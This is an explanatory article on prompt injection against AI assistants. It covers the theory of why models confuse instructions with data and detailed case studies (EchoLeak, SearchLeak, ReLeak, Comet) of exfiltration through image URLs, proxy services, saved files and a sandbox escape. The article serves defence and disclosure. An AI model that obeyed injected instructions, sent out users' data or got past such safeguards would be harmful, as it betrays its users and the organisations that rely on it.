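# Prompt injection and data theft in AI assistants: how deployed systems can be turned to surveillance, and how such flaws are fixed and disclosed

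## What an AI assistant can read and do, and how outsiders can instruct it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a product built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Early assistants answered from what the model had learned in training and what the user typed. Current ones also search the web, open the user's mail and files, keep notes between conversations, and act on the user's behalf by sending messages, moving meetings or controlling home devices. This wider access has created a security problem called prompt injection, in which someone other than the user puts instructions in material the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them. If the assistant can also send information to outsiders, it may leak the user's private data.

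### One request, from the user's words to the answer

When a user types "summarise my unread mail", those words are a small part of what the model receives. The context window is all the text and other input available to a model when it produces its next output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, developer documentation for the assistant Claude, the window holds the user's messages, the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the assistant), any images and documents, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever those tools return. In the largest current Claude models it has room for a million tokens, or word fragments, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a morning's mail fits easily.

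Some of this text is in place before the user types anything. Many assistants have persistent memory, which consists of notes that the assistant keeps about a user and loads into later conversations. If the user says on Tuesday that she likes short summaries, the assistant writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts that note at the start of a new conversation. The note adds text to the model's window but doesn't change the model itself.

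The unread mail is not in the window yet, and the model cannot fetch it alone, because a language model only produces output. But it can output a request for a tool, which is a function the assistant can call to do something such as search mail, open a web address or run code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the request (here, a search for unread messages). Ordinary software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then request another tool, perhaps to open a long message in full, and this repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a request. In each round, the choice of tool depends on what the window contains, which by the second round includes the mail.

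The search succeeds because the user has already set up a connector, a standing link that gives the assistant access to an outside account such as a mailbox or file store. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limits a personal Google connection to content that the user's own account can open and that the user has authorised. If memory is on, information from the connected account may also affect later conversations, though some sources and workflows block new memories. Eligible users can also create a task that runs whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, so that the assistant processes mail without being asked each time.

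The loop ends when the model writes the summary and the user reads it. Nothing has gone wrong, but the user wrote only four words of the text that went into that answer. The operator wrote a few pages, and the people who had sent her mail wrote the rest. Their mail is untrusted content, meaning anything the assistant reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations are also untrusted content. Mail is the clearest example because anyone who knows the user's address can send it.

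### Instructions from the wrong person

The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a passage but instead followed an order contained in it. A day later the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. That same week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly got it to disclose its own instructions and post absurdities.

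In all these cases the person typing was also the attacker, which is called direct prompt injection. These attacks mostly harmed whoever ran the product. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can, without using the product, leave instructions in a web page, an email or a document and wait for another person's assistant to retrieve them. They named this indirect prompt injection, in which the assistant follows instructions placed in untrusted content as if they came from its user.

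The American standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction. In its taxonomy, the direct attacker is the system's primary user, while the indirect attacker is a third party who controls a resource the model takes in, and the primary user is often the one harmed. Theft of a user's data is almost entirely indirect, because nobody needs to trick an assistant into handing over their own mail. Indirect attacks also spread with less effort. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

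Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its training or its operator's instructions tell it to refuse. The two often occur together, but a thief may not need a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues note that an injected instruction may succeed without one if it asks for something the model would ordinarily do, and a mail assistant searches mailboxes and forwards messages every day. The action is harmful because of who asked for it. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions from any source and cannot reliably rank them by where they came from. Models do not obey every time, however. The same hostile message may fail in one run and work in the next, which makes the danger hard to measure and easy to underestimate.

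### What a thief needs

An outsider benefits only if private data is exfiltrated, meaning moved out of the system to someone not entitled to it. The obvious route for a mail assistant is to send an email, but Willison counts many others, including a request to a web address, the loading of an image, and a link that the user clicks. Each of these contacts another computer and can carry information to it.

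Attacks also differ in how much the victim must do. In a zero-click attack, the victim does not have to open a link, open a file or approve anything. Some definitions are narrower, which matters when comparing claims. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) reserve "0-click" for attacks that need no user interaction, and place attacks that start when the user asks about recent mail or upcoming meetings one step below. Both count as zero-click under the broader definition above, because the victim has only used the product normally. When a task starts automatically with each new message, the victim does not even have to ask a question.

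An assistant has excessive tool access when it has permissions or functions that its task does not need. The standard example comes from *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In the example, a personal assistant is supposed to summarise incoming mail, but the add-on its developer chose can also send mail. A hostile message then makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker.

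OWASP offers three remedies for this case. The developer can use an add-on that only reads mail, or keep the existing one but log in to the mail service with read-only permission, so that the service rejects any attempt to send. Alternatively, the assistant can draft messages and leave the user to review and send each one. The read-only permission blocks sending even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. The review step leaves the ability to send in place and relies on the user's attention.

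Real products often ask for more access than a summary requires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that ChatGPT requests permission to read, compose and send Gmail messages, and OpenAI's own list of permissions confirms it. Whether that is excessive depends on the task. Many people want an assistant that answers mail as well as summarising it, and they need to grant all of this access. For someone who only wants summaries, the ability to compose and send is unnecessary, and an attacker could use it. OWASP's category "excessive agency" covers both unnecessary access and assistants that take serious actions without asking. It ranked sixth on the 2025 list and third on the new one, which OWASP (2026) prepared by testing expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents.

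### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal the data.

Take an assistant that browses the web and can open any address, but has no connectors and no memory, in a conversation where the user has asked only about train times. A hostile page may well take control of it. The assistant may then open whatever address the attacker likes, and the most the attacker can learn is that somebody wants to catch a train. What is missing is private data. (If the user had pasted in a medical letter first, it would no longer be missing.)

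Another assistant works on the user's private diary, which nobody else can write to, and can send mail. It might mail a page to the wrong person by mistake, but an attacker can't make it do so because outsiders have no way to give it instructions. That would change if the user connected a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, since an invitation can contain instructions.

The last one reads the whole mailbox, including hostile messages, and shows its summary as plain text on the screen. It cannot send mail, open web addresses, or display images or clickable links. A hostile message could make it gather every bank statement in the mailbox, but it would show them to the user, who already has them.

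The argument is sound, but it applies only to theft. The mail reader that cannot send data out can still give its user a false summary, a harm that Greshake and colleagues treat separately. The argument also requires the missing element to be completely absent, and people can provide a way to send data out. In a test on Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues had the model coax the user into giving a name and then offer a link that contained it.

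The three elements easily come together. A mailbox connector that can read and send supplies all of them. Users can also combine them without noticing, by adding one tool that reads private files, another that reads public pages and a third that makes web requests. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools to assistants, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, which leaves no single vendor able to protect them. Where vendors did control the whole product, he found that they usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is understandable, because access to private data is the reason for having the assistant, and much of the untrusted content arrives with that data.

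### Theft and surveillance

A theft can take only seconds. The user asks for a summary, instructions in a hostile message cause the assistant to send out the data it can reach, and the attacker gets the mailbox as it stood at that moment. Surveillance also captures what the victim writes, plans and does afterwards, so the attacker needs repeated or continuing access. The terms for these in ordinary malware are "infostealer" and "spyware", and Brodt and colleagues apply both to attacks on assistants.

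Injected instructions sit in the context window, so they do not automatically carry over to a new conversation. An attacker can send new hostile messages and hope that the assistant reads each one, but there are easier ways to keep control. Greshake and colleagues tested two on a chat application they had built around GPT-4, with imitation tools and prepared content. In one test, hostile text led the model to save part of the instructions in the application's simple memory. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the instructions took effect again. In the other test, an already compromised model fetched new instructions from a mock server under the attacker's control, which would let an attacker change the aim from day to day. The instructions in both tests were harmless (the model began to talk like a pirate),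 so the experiments showed that control could last but did not demonstrate surveillance.

A memory planted this way is also hard for a user to remove. OpenAI warns that disconnecting an account does not delete saved memories, so if a hostile message planted one, it could remain after the user disconnected the account the message came through.

A watched assistant could reveal the user's conversations with it, which may include things the user has told nobody else. Connectors can also expose mail and calendar entries. Location is often available too. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that connected apps may receive an approximate location in normal use, and a precise one if the user enables it. An assistant can even expose the camera without controlling it directly, if it can open another application that does. Nassi and colleagues obtained mail, meetings, location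 and live video in tests on their own Gemini accounts. They reported their findings to Google, which has since deployed defences. Their scale of harm to privacy rates knowledge of the victim's town or neighbourhood as "moderate", calendar entries as "severe", and mail, passwords or live recording as "critical". However, the scale rates one disclosure at a time, and a daily record of the victim's town over several months is more sensitive than a single reading.

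In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that practitioners had again ranked prompt injection as the top risk of language models, although relatively few incidents had been recorded. The ranking and the incident count draw on different kinds of evidence. Conceptual analysis can explain why the weakness exists, but not how often anyone exploits it. A demonstration on a live product proves that a particular theft was possible at the time. Observation of real attacks shows what attackers attempt, except for attacks that nobody detected. Controlled tests give success rates for the models and attacks tested.

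## Conceptual analysis: why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives its context window as one sequence of tokens. The operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all go through the same calculation, which yields a probability for each possible next token. No part of that calculation is reserved for commands, so the model has to infer from the text itself where a passage came from and how much weight to give it.

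To help models tell instructions from data, developers label each stretch of text with a role tag, a short marker that identifies it as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. They also train models to treat text under the tool tag as information only. But a tag is itself text in the same sequence, and the model may not give it enough weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

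In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning, which normally has its own tag. The classifier scored that text as 85% "reasoning" with the correct tags and 83% with no tags at all. The score was still 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

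### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds each query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor types into a "name" box. The database reads the result as a single command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to extract the whole database. The standard remedy, the parameterised query, removes this flaw. The program sends the query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

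Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the two have a similar cause. But in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database executes instructions and stores or uses data, so the fix for SQL injection enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction. Detecting attacks, marking passages as data and training the model to prefer real instructions are all attempts to add one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, which leaves developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

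He also warns that if developers build language models into most applications on the assumption that a fix will arrive, a wave of attacks could follow, as it did with SQL injection. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

The possible damage differs too. Brodt and colleagues point out that SQL injection usually affects only the database, whereas an injected prompt can use any tool or permission the application has.

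### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its own greater authority for them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident behind the name. Customers of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, could run its compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive debugging notes. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote it. The user's own permissions didn't matter, because the compiler had permission to write in that directory and could not specify whose authority it was using for each file.

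Hardy proposed solving this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging notes. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

A mail assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It has the user's permission to search and send mail, and a stranger's message can supply the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that the risk cannot be removed as it can in the classical case. A programmer can write one line of code that uses the customer's authority and another that uses the compiler's. But when a model reads a user's request along with forty emails and then asks to send a message, nothing in its output reliably shows which text caused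 it. The idea of limiting the deputy's authority does carry over from the older problem. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text.

Models can misjudge what the user has authorised even when nobody is attacking. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested assistants on 100 email threads in which a colleague requested both an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped sending them, but GPT-5.2 still did so in 12% of cases.

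### Promptware: what can follow an injection

If an assistant will sometimes follow the wrong person, the damage depends on what the attacker can do next. Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware, and divide the attacks into seven stages. (The January 2026 version of their paper had five; the February revision added reconnaissance and command and control.)

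1. Initial access: hostile instructions enter the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusal, if it would refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected instructions cause the model to identify the data and tools within reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions remain available for later use, in the assistant's memory or in a stored document.
5. Command and control: the assistant repeatedly fetches new instructions from a source the attacker controls.
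6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other applications, users or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or money.

An attack can skip stages, and a simple theft may need only initial access and the final action. Persistence, together with command and control, turns a theft into surveillance. Instructions in the assistant's memory persist more reliably than those in an email or document, which the assistant must retrieve again. An attacker can spy without command and control, as in the Gemini calendar attack, but must then decide in advance what to collect.

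Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages, at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. The summary table lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, and adding up the individual entries also gives 22. The introduction's figure matches the cases from 2025 and 2026 alone. No attack had more than five stages.

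None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of twelve in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. This apparent rise is hard to interpret because the researchers chose prominent cases instead of drawing a sample. Most were demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the last attack. The stage count also depends on generous definitions. The table lists 17 cases as having persistence, but in nine of them the hostile text only stayed in a message, document or similar source that the assistant might read again. Only two cases, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot, achieved command and control through prompts alone. The review is good evidence that attackers can combine these stages on real products, but weak evidence about how common such attacks are.

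In a shorter article for Lawfare, the same researchers wrote that prompt injection cannot be fixed in current language models, and that defenders should assume attackers will gain initial access and should try to block the later stages of the attack. Blocking those stages makes sense whether or not prompt injection can be fixed, but the claim that it cannot be fixed needs closer examination.

### Can the flaw be removed in principle?

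Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that no defence working entirely inside an ordinary model can guarantee perfect prevention. They begin with a detector that tries to tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

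½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong one time in twenty. Ordinary words such as "you" and "should" occur in operators' instructions and in strangers' mail, and each word enters the model with the same representation in both, so TV is below 1 at that point. The untrusted text must also be able to influence the output, or the assistant could not summarise it. Developers can train the model to resist attacks, but they can train it on only a finite number of examples, and an attacker can express the same request in endless ways.

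The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Deeper in the model, where each word's representation also reflects its context, the overlap is an assumption. The researchers supported it with measurements on one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which separated the two kinds of text partly but never completely. The step about finite training rules out a guarantee but does not show that a successful attack exists, and it would apply to almost anything a model learns. The proof does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about permissions to software outside the model.

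Another difficulty is that the theorem's security property requires only that a model's decisions stay the same when someone encodes the same request differently. A model that obeyed every hostile email could satisfy this if it also obeyed the re-encoded versions. The theorem therefore does not cover much of the ordinary problem, in which an assistant carries out a stranger's plainly worded request.

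Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian address that problem with an argument that does not depend on how the model is built. They think separating instructions from data is the wrong goal, because useful assistants must act on some of what they read. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim rather than a command, and the right response depends on whether it is true. A defence that stops the assistant from acting on outside content would also make it ignore genuine approvals.

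Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the assistant, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker invented it. Since the assistant has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability. If it acts 90% of the time, it carries out 90% of these attacks and blocks 10% of the genuine requests. If it acts 10% of the time, it carries out 10% of the attacks but blocks 90% of the genuine requests. It can avoid this tradeoff only with more information, such as a cryptographic signature from the sender, a check against company records or a question to the user.

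Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, since their existence depends on what the assistant can verify. For data theft, the trade-off may often be mild. Few people need an assistant to forward their bank statements because a stranger's email claims they agreed to it, and asking them first is little trouble. The trade-off is worse for a workplace assistant that is supposed to send documents to outsiders all day without interrupting anyone.

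### Ranking sources and living with some failures

A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data can still learn one well enough to be useful. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on an explicit order of priority that ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. During training, another model wrote low-priority messages intended to make GPT-5-Mini break a high-priority rule, and a short program checked whether it had kept the rule. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also improved on kinds of attack and task that were not in the training data. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, although two measures of chat quality fell slightly.

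This result counts against the claim in Brodt and colleagues' Lawfare article that a model processes a malicious instruction in a document "with the same authority as a system command". A trained model usually gives such an instruction less authority, but this ranking is a learned tendency and still failed in about one in eight of those human tests. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise reports that models can give too much internal weight to a lower-priority request.

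OpenAI argues more broadly that imperfect resistance may be good enough. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams, which are unlikely ever to be fully solved but can be made rarer and more expensive to carry out. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed. The employer accepts this and limits how much any one worker can give away. People with full access to their own mail fall for phishing (messages that trick them into revealing passwords or sending money), and nobody concludes that they should stop using email. Requiring proof that an assistant can never be fooled would hold it to a higher standard than any office sets for its staff. OpenAI expects that a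 sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does.

This argument rightly rejects perfection as the standard. The news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, objects that users can learn to recognise scams, whereas only the vendor can repair a technical weakness, so the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. That objection is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also proposes limits on what a deceived assistant can do.

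A more important difference is that employees vary, while millions of people may use the same model, so a message that works on it once may work again for many other users. It may also work on other companies' models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took emails that had worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three other models, where they succeeded 63% to 93% of the time. Attackers can also keep trying. If each message has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a hundred messages give a 63% chance of at least one success.

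Whether a failure rate is low enough therefore depends on how many attempts an assistant faces and how much it could give away. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. To apply that advice, a company needs to know how often attackers try and how often attacks succeed against its product, and neither number can be derived from the way models process text. Pant and colleagues' formula requires a value for TV that nobody has measured for a deployed assistant, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof gives no estimate of how many real emails pose the dilemma it describes. Even measured success rates are hard to compare because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions, existing studies use different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

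## Demonstrations on live products: stealing workplace data

Security researchers have tested whether these thefts work on assistants that companies already use. In a typical demonstration, they attack their own account and check whether its private data reaches a server they control. The best-documented cases involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams that answers questions using an organisation's mail, files and chats.

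### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak an organisation's internal data. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and published it that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. Ravia (2025) gives Aim Labs' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*, based on the public record.

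Copilot could read the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history. When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched these sources and put whatever seemed relevant into its context window. Outsiders could not question Copilot, but by emailing an employee they could add text to the sources it searched.

The attack began with an email to an employee that contained instructions but no attachment or malware. If the employee later asked Copilot about a project's budget, Copilot might retrieve the email along with the budget documents. The email's instructions would then lead Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in its context window and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it would send the item to the attacker's server.

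EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, and nobody had to open the email. It worked only if someone used Copilot and Copilot retrieved that email. Aim wrote the email to match questions on many workplace topics. This worked in Aim's tests, but Ravia does not report how often.

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send mail on its own, so the attack had to get the data out when the answer was displayed. The first of Microsoft's several protections was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions before they reach the model. It let the email through because the text resembled ordinary business correspondence. Ravia attributes such failures partly to a shortage of good training examples, since hostile instructions can be on any subject and in any tone.

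Microsoft also removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed some forms of link, so the researchers could still steal data if the user clicked one. To avoid needing a click, they replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser blocked the image because Microsoft let Copilot's page load images only from an approved list of sites. The researchers then found a Microsoft service on the list that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser could contact that service and the service would contact the attacker's server.

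Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, but the researchers also suppressed the reference to their email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

According to Ravia, the attack could have taken the whole conversation with Copilot, any mail or documents Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than everything Copilot had permission to read, because the attack took data from the context window. What the attacker could get therefore depended largely on what the employee had been asking about.

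Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping some links and embedded images from external email and reportedly added options to keep such email out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none.

Published severity scores for the flaw differ. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats that score, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page from a commercial tracking service, lists 7.5. The lower score is based on the assumptions that the damage is confined to the vulnerable system and that the attacker can read data but not alter it.

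#### What kind of flaw it was

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is close to Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia justifies the extra term by pointing to buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had distinguished one type, the stack overflow, they could build a specific defence against it.

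The analogy with stack overflows is imperfect because a defence against them can check whether a particular piece of memory has changed, and a model's output offers nothing similar to check. A developer can more easily control what enters the model's context window. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asks for it. A user who wants a summary of today's mail would still be exposed, because the summary has to cover outside mail.

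The case study also assesses eight defences against the steps of the attack and predicts that four would stop the zero-click leak. These are lists of permitted addresses, stricter browser rules, a controlled service for loading images, and human approval. Although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests", Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere that they neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments. The paper also contradicts itself on the internal-sources rule, under which Copilot never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer internal questions. The table marks this rule as failing against the zero-click leak, but the text says that EchoLeak "fails by design" under it. The text is more convincing, because the rule would keep the hostile instructions from reaching the model.

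Both accounts call EchoLeak a first. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks on major products had required the user to point the assistant at a hostile source, or had tight limits on what could leave. Reddy and Gujral call it the "First Real-World" exploit in their title, where "real-world" means that the product was in commercial use, since nobody is known to have attacked a real victim. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw less novelty in it and described it as an extended version of a theft that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

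### SearchLeak

A year later, Taler and his colleagues at another company, the data-security firm Varonis, found a different way to attack Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes their attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that searches company mail, meetings and files. This one required the victim to click a link, which could arrive by email or any chat service and led to a genuine Microsoft address.

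The link contained a search request, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened, without the victim typing anything. Such links are useful for ordinary searches such as "holiday policy". In the demonstration, the request was an instruction to find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker's text arrived in the box reserved for the user's own request, rather than in a document that Copilot was supposed to treat as data. A model that ranked its sources perfectly would therefore still have given the text the user's authority. Training of the kind Guo and colleagues tested cannot help when the software has already attributed the text to the wrong person. The obvious remedy is for Copilot to show the request and wait for the user to submit it.

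Two further protections failed. Microsoft had the browser display any code in Copilot's answers as harmless text, but only once each answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The list of approved sites failed much as it had in EchoLeak, because it included Bing, which had a feature that fetched images from outside addresses. Varonis advises companies to treat any approved site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for stealing data.

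Taler lists email contents, calendar entries, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. That list is an inference from what Copilot could read for the user. The published demonstration took only the subject line of an email, so The Next Web's headline, *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, goes beyond the evidence. A subject line can still be enough to do harm, because some services put login codes there. An attacker who already had the victim's password could use such a code during the few minutes it was valid.

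Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official notice for CVE-2026-42824, rates the flaw "critical" and reports that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, that there was no known exploitation, and that customers did not need to do anything. It does not explain what Microsoft changed. The notice also gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, though, which is "medium" on that scale. The score is lower than EchoLeak's 7.5 only because the attack needs the victim to click; the other components are the same. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had scored SearchLeak at 7.5, but The Next Web found a score of 6.5 there.

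### ReLeak

Aim Security's researchers returned to Copilot in 2026 as Cato AI Labs, after the network-security company Cato Networks had bought their firm. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot. Cato had reported them in July and August, and Microsoft fixed them between September and mid-November.

All three attacks started the same way as EchoLeak. An outsider emailed an employee, who didn't open the message but later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot then retrieved the email and followed its instructions. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the attacks again got past Microsoft's protection against injected instructions. They differed in how they sent the data out.

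The first route (CVE-2026-124115) used an image in Copilot's answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, sending a request with the confidential data in its address to Bing, which passed it to the researchers' server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel through Bing but needed a click.

In the second (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved the file to the company's storage. Microsoft's systems followed the link when they processed the new file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the data reached the researchers' server one to eight minutes after the chat had ended, although nobody had opened the file. An employee who noticed something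 odd in the answer and immediately closed the window could still have lost the data.

The third flaw (CVE-2026-78501) involved the sandbox where Copilot runs small programs it writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this one. The researchers broke that isolation and had a program send confidential data straight to an outside server, without needing an image or a link. Antipov reports that Microsoft scored the flaw at 8.6, after an initial 7.4.

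The third route complicates the advice to put firm limits in the software around a model, because the limit that failed here was a conventional one that did not depend on the model's judgement. Engineers can find and fix a flaw in a sandbox, unlike prompt injection itself. But until September, a company that had read the documentation and let Copilot run code on sensitive files was relying on a guarantee that did not hold.

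Cato's researchers found these routes by directing AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Other Microsoft tools for building agents can use the same code-running feature, but Antipov says nobody has confirmed the flaw in them.

### Beyond one product and one vendor

Copilot Cowork, a separate Microsoft product, had a related problem in May 2026. Willison (2026) described how its agents could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could include images from outside sites, so opening a message could send data to an attacker, including links that would let anyone download the user's files.

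An attack like those on Microsoft's products also worked on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Brave, which makes a competing browser, described it in an August 2025 report, *Agentic Browser Security*. Comet's assistant could read web pages and act on any site where the user was logged in. Brave's researchers put instructions in a public Reddit comment, opened the page in Comet and asked for a summary. The assistant looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, where an attacker could collect them.

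Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Browsers normally stop one website from reading data on another, but this rule gave no protection because the assistant had the user's access to every site. Perplexity changed the product after Brave's report, but Brave found the first fix incomplete and wrote after publication that the problem was still not fully solved.

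| Case | Finder and publication | What the victim did | How the data left | Protections that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs, June 2025 | Asked Copilot a work question | Image in the answer | Injection classifier, link filter, approved-site list |
| Comet | Brave, August 2025 | Asked for a page summary | Public reply to a comment | Separation of page text from the user's request |
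| SearchLeak | Varonis, June 2026 | Clicked a Microsoft link | Image in the answer, through Bing | Output check, approved-site list |
| ReLeak, images | Cato AI Labs, December 2026 | Asked Copilot a work question | Image in the answer, through Bing | Injection protection, control of image requests |
| ReLeak, files | Cato AI Labs, December 2026 | Asked Copilot a work question | Link in a saved file | Injection protection, background file processing |
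| ReLeak, code | Cato AI Labs, December 2026 | Asked Copilot a work question | Program run by Copilot | Injection protection, sandbox |

### How much a demonstration can prove

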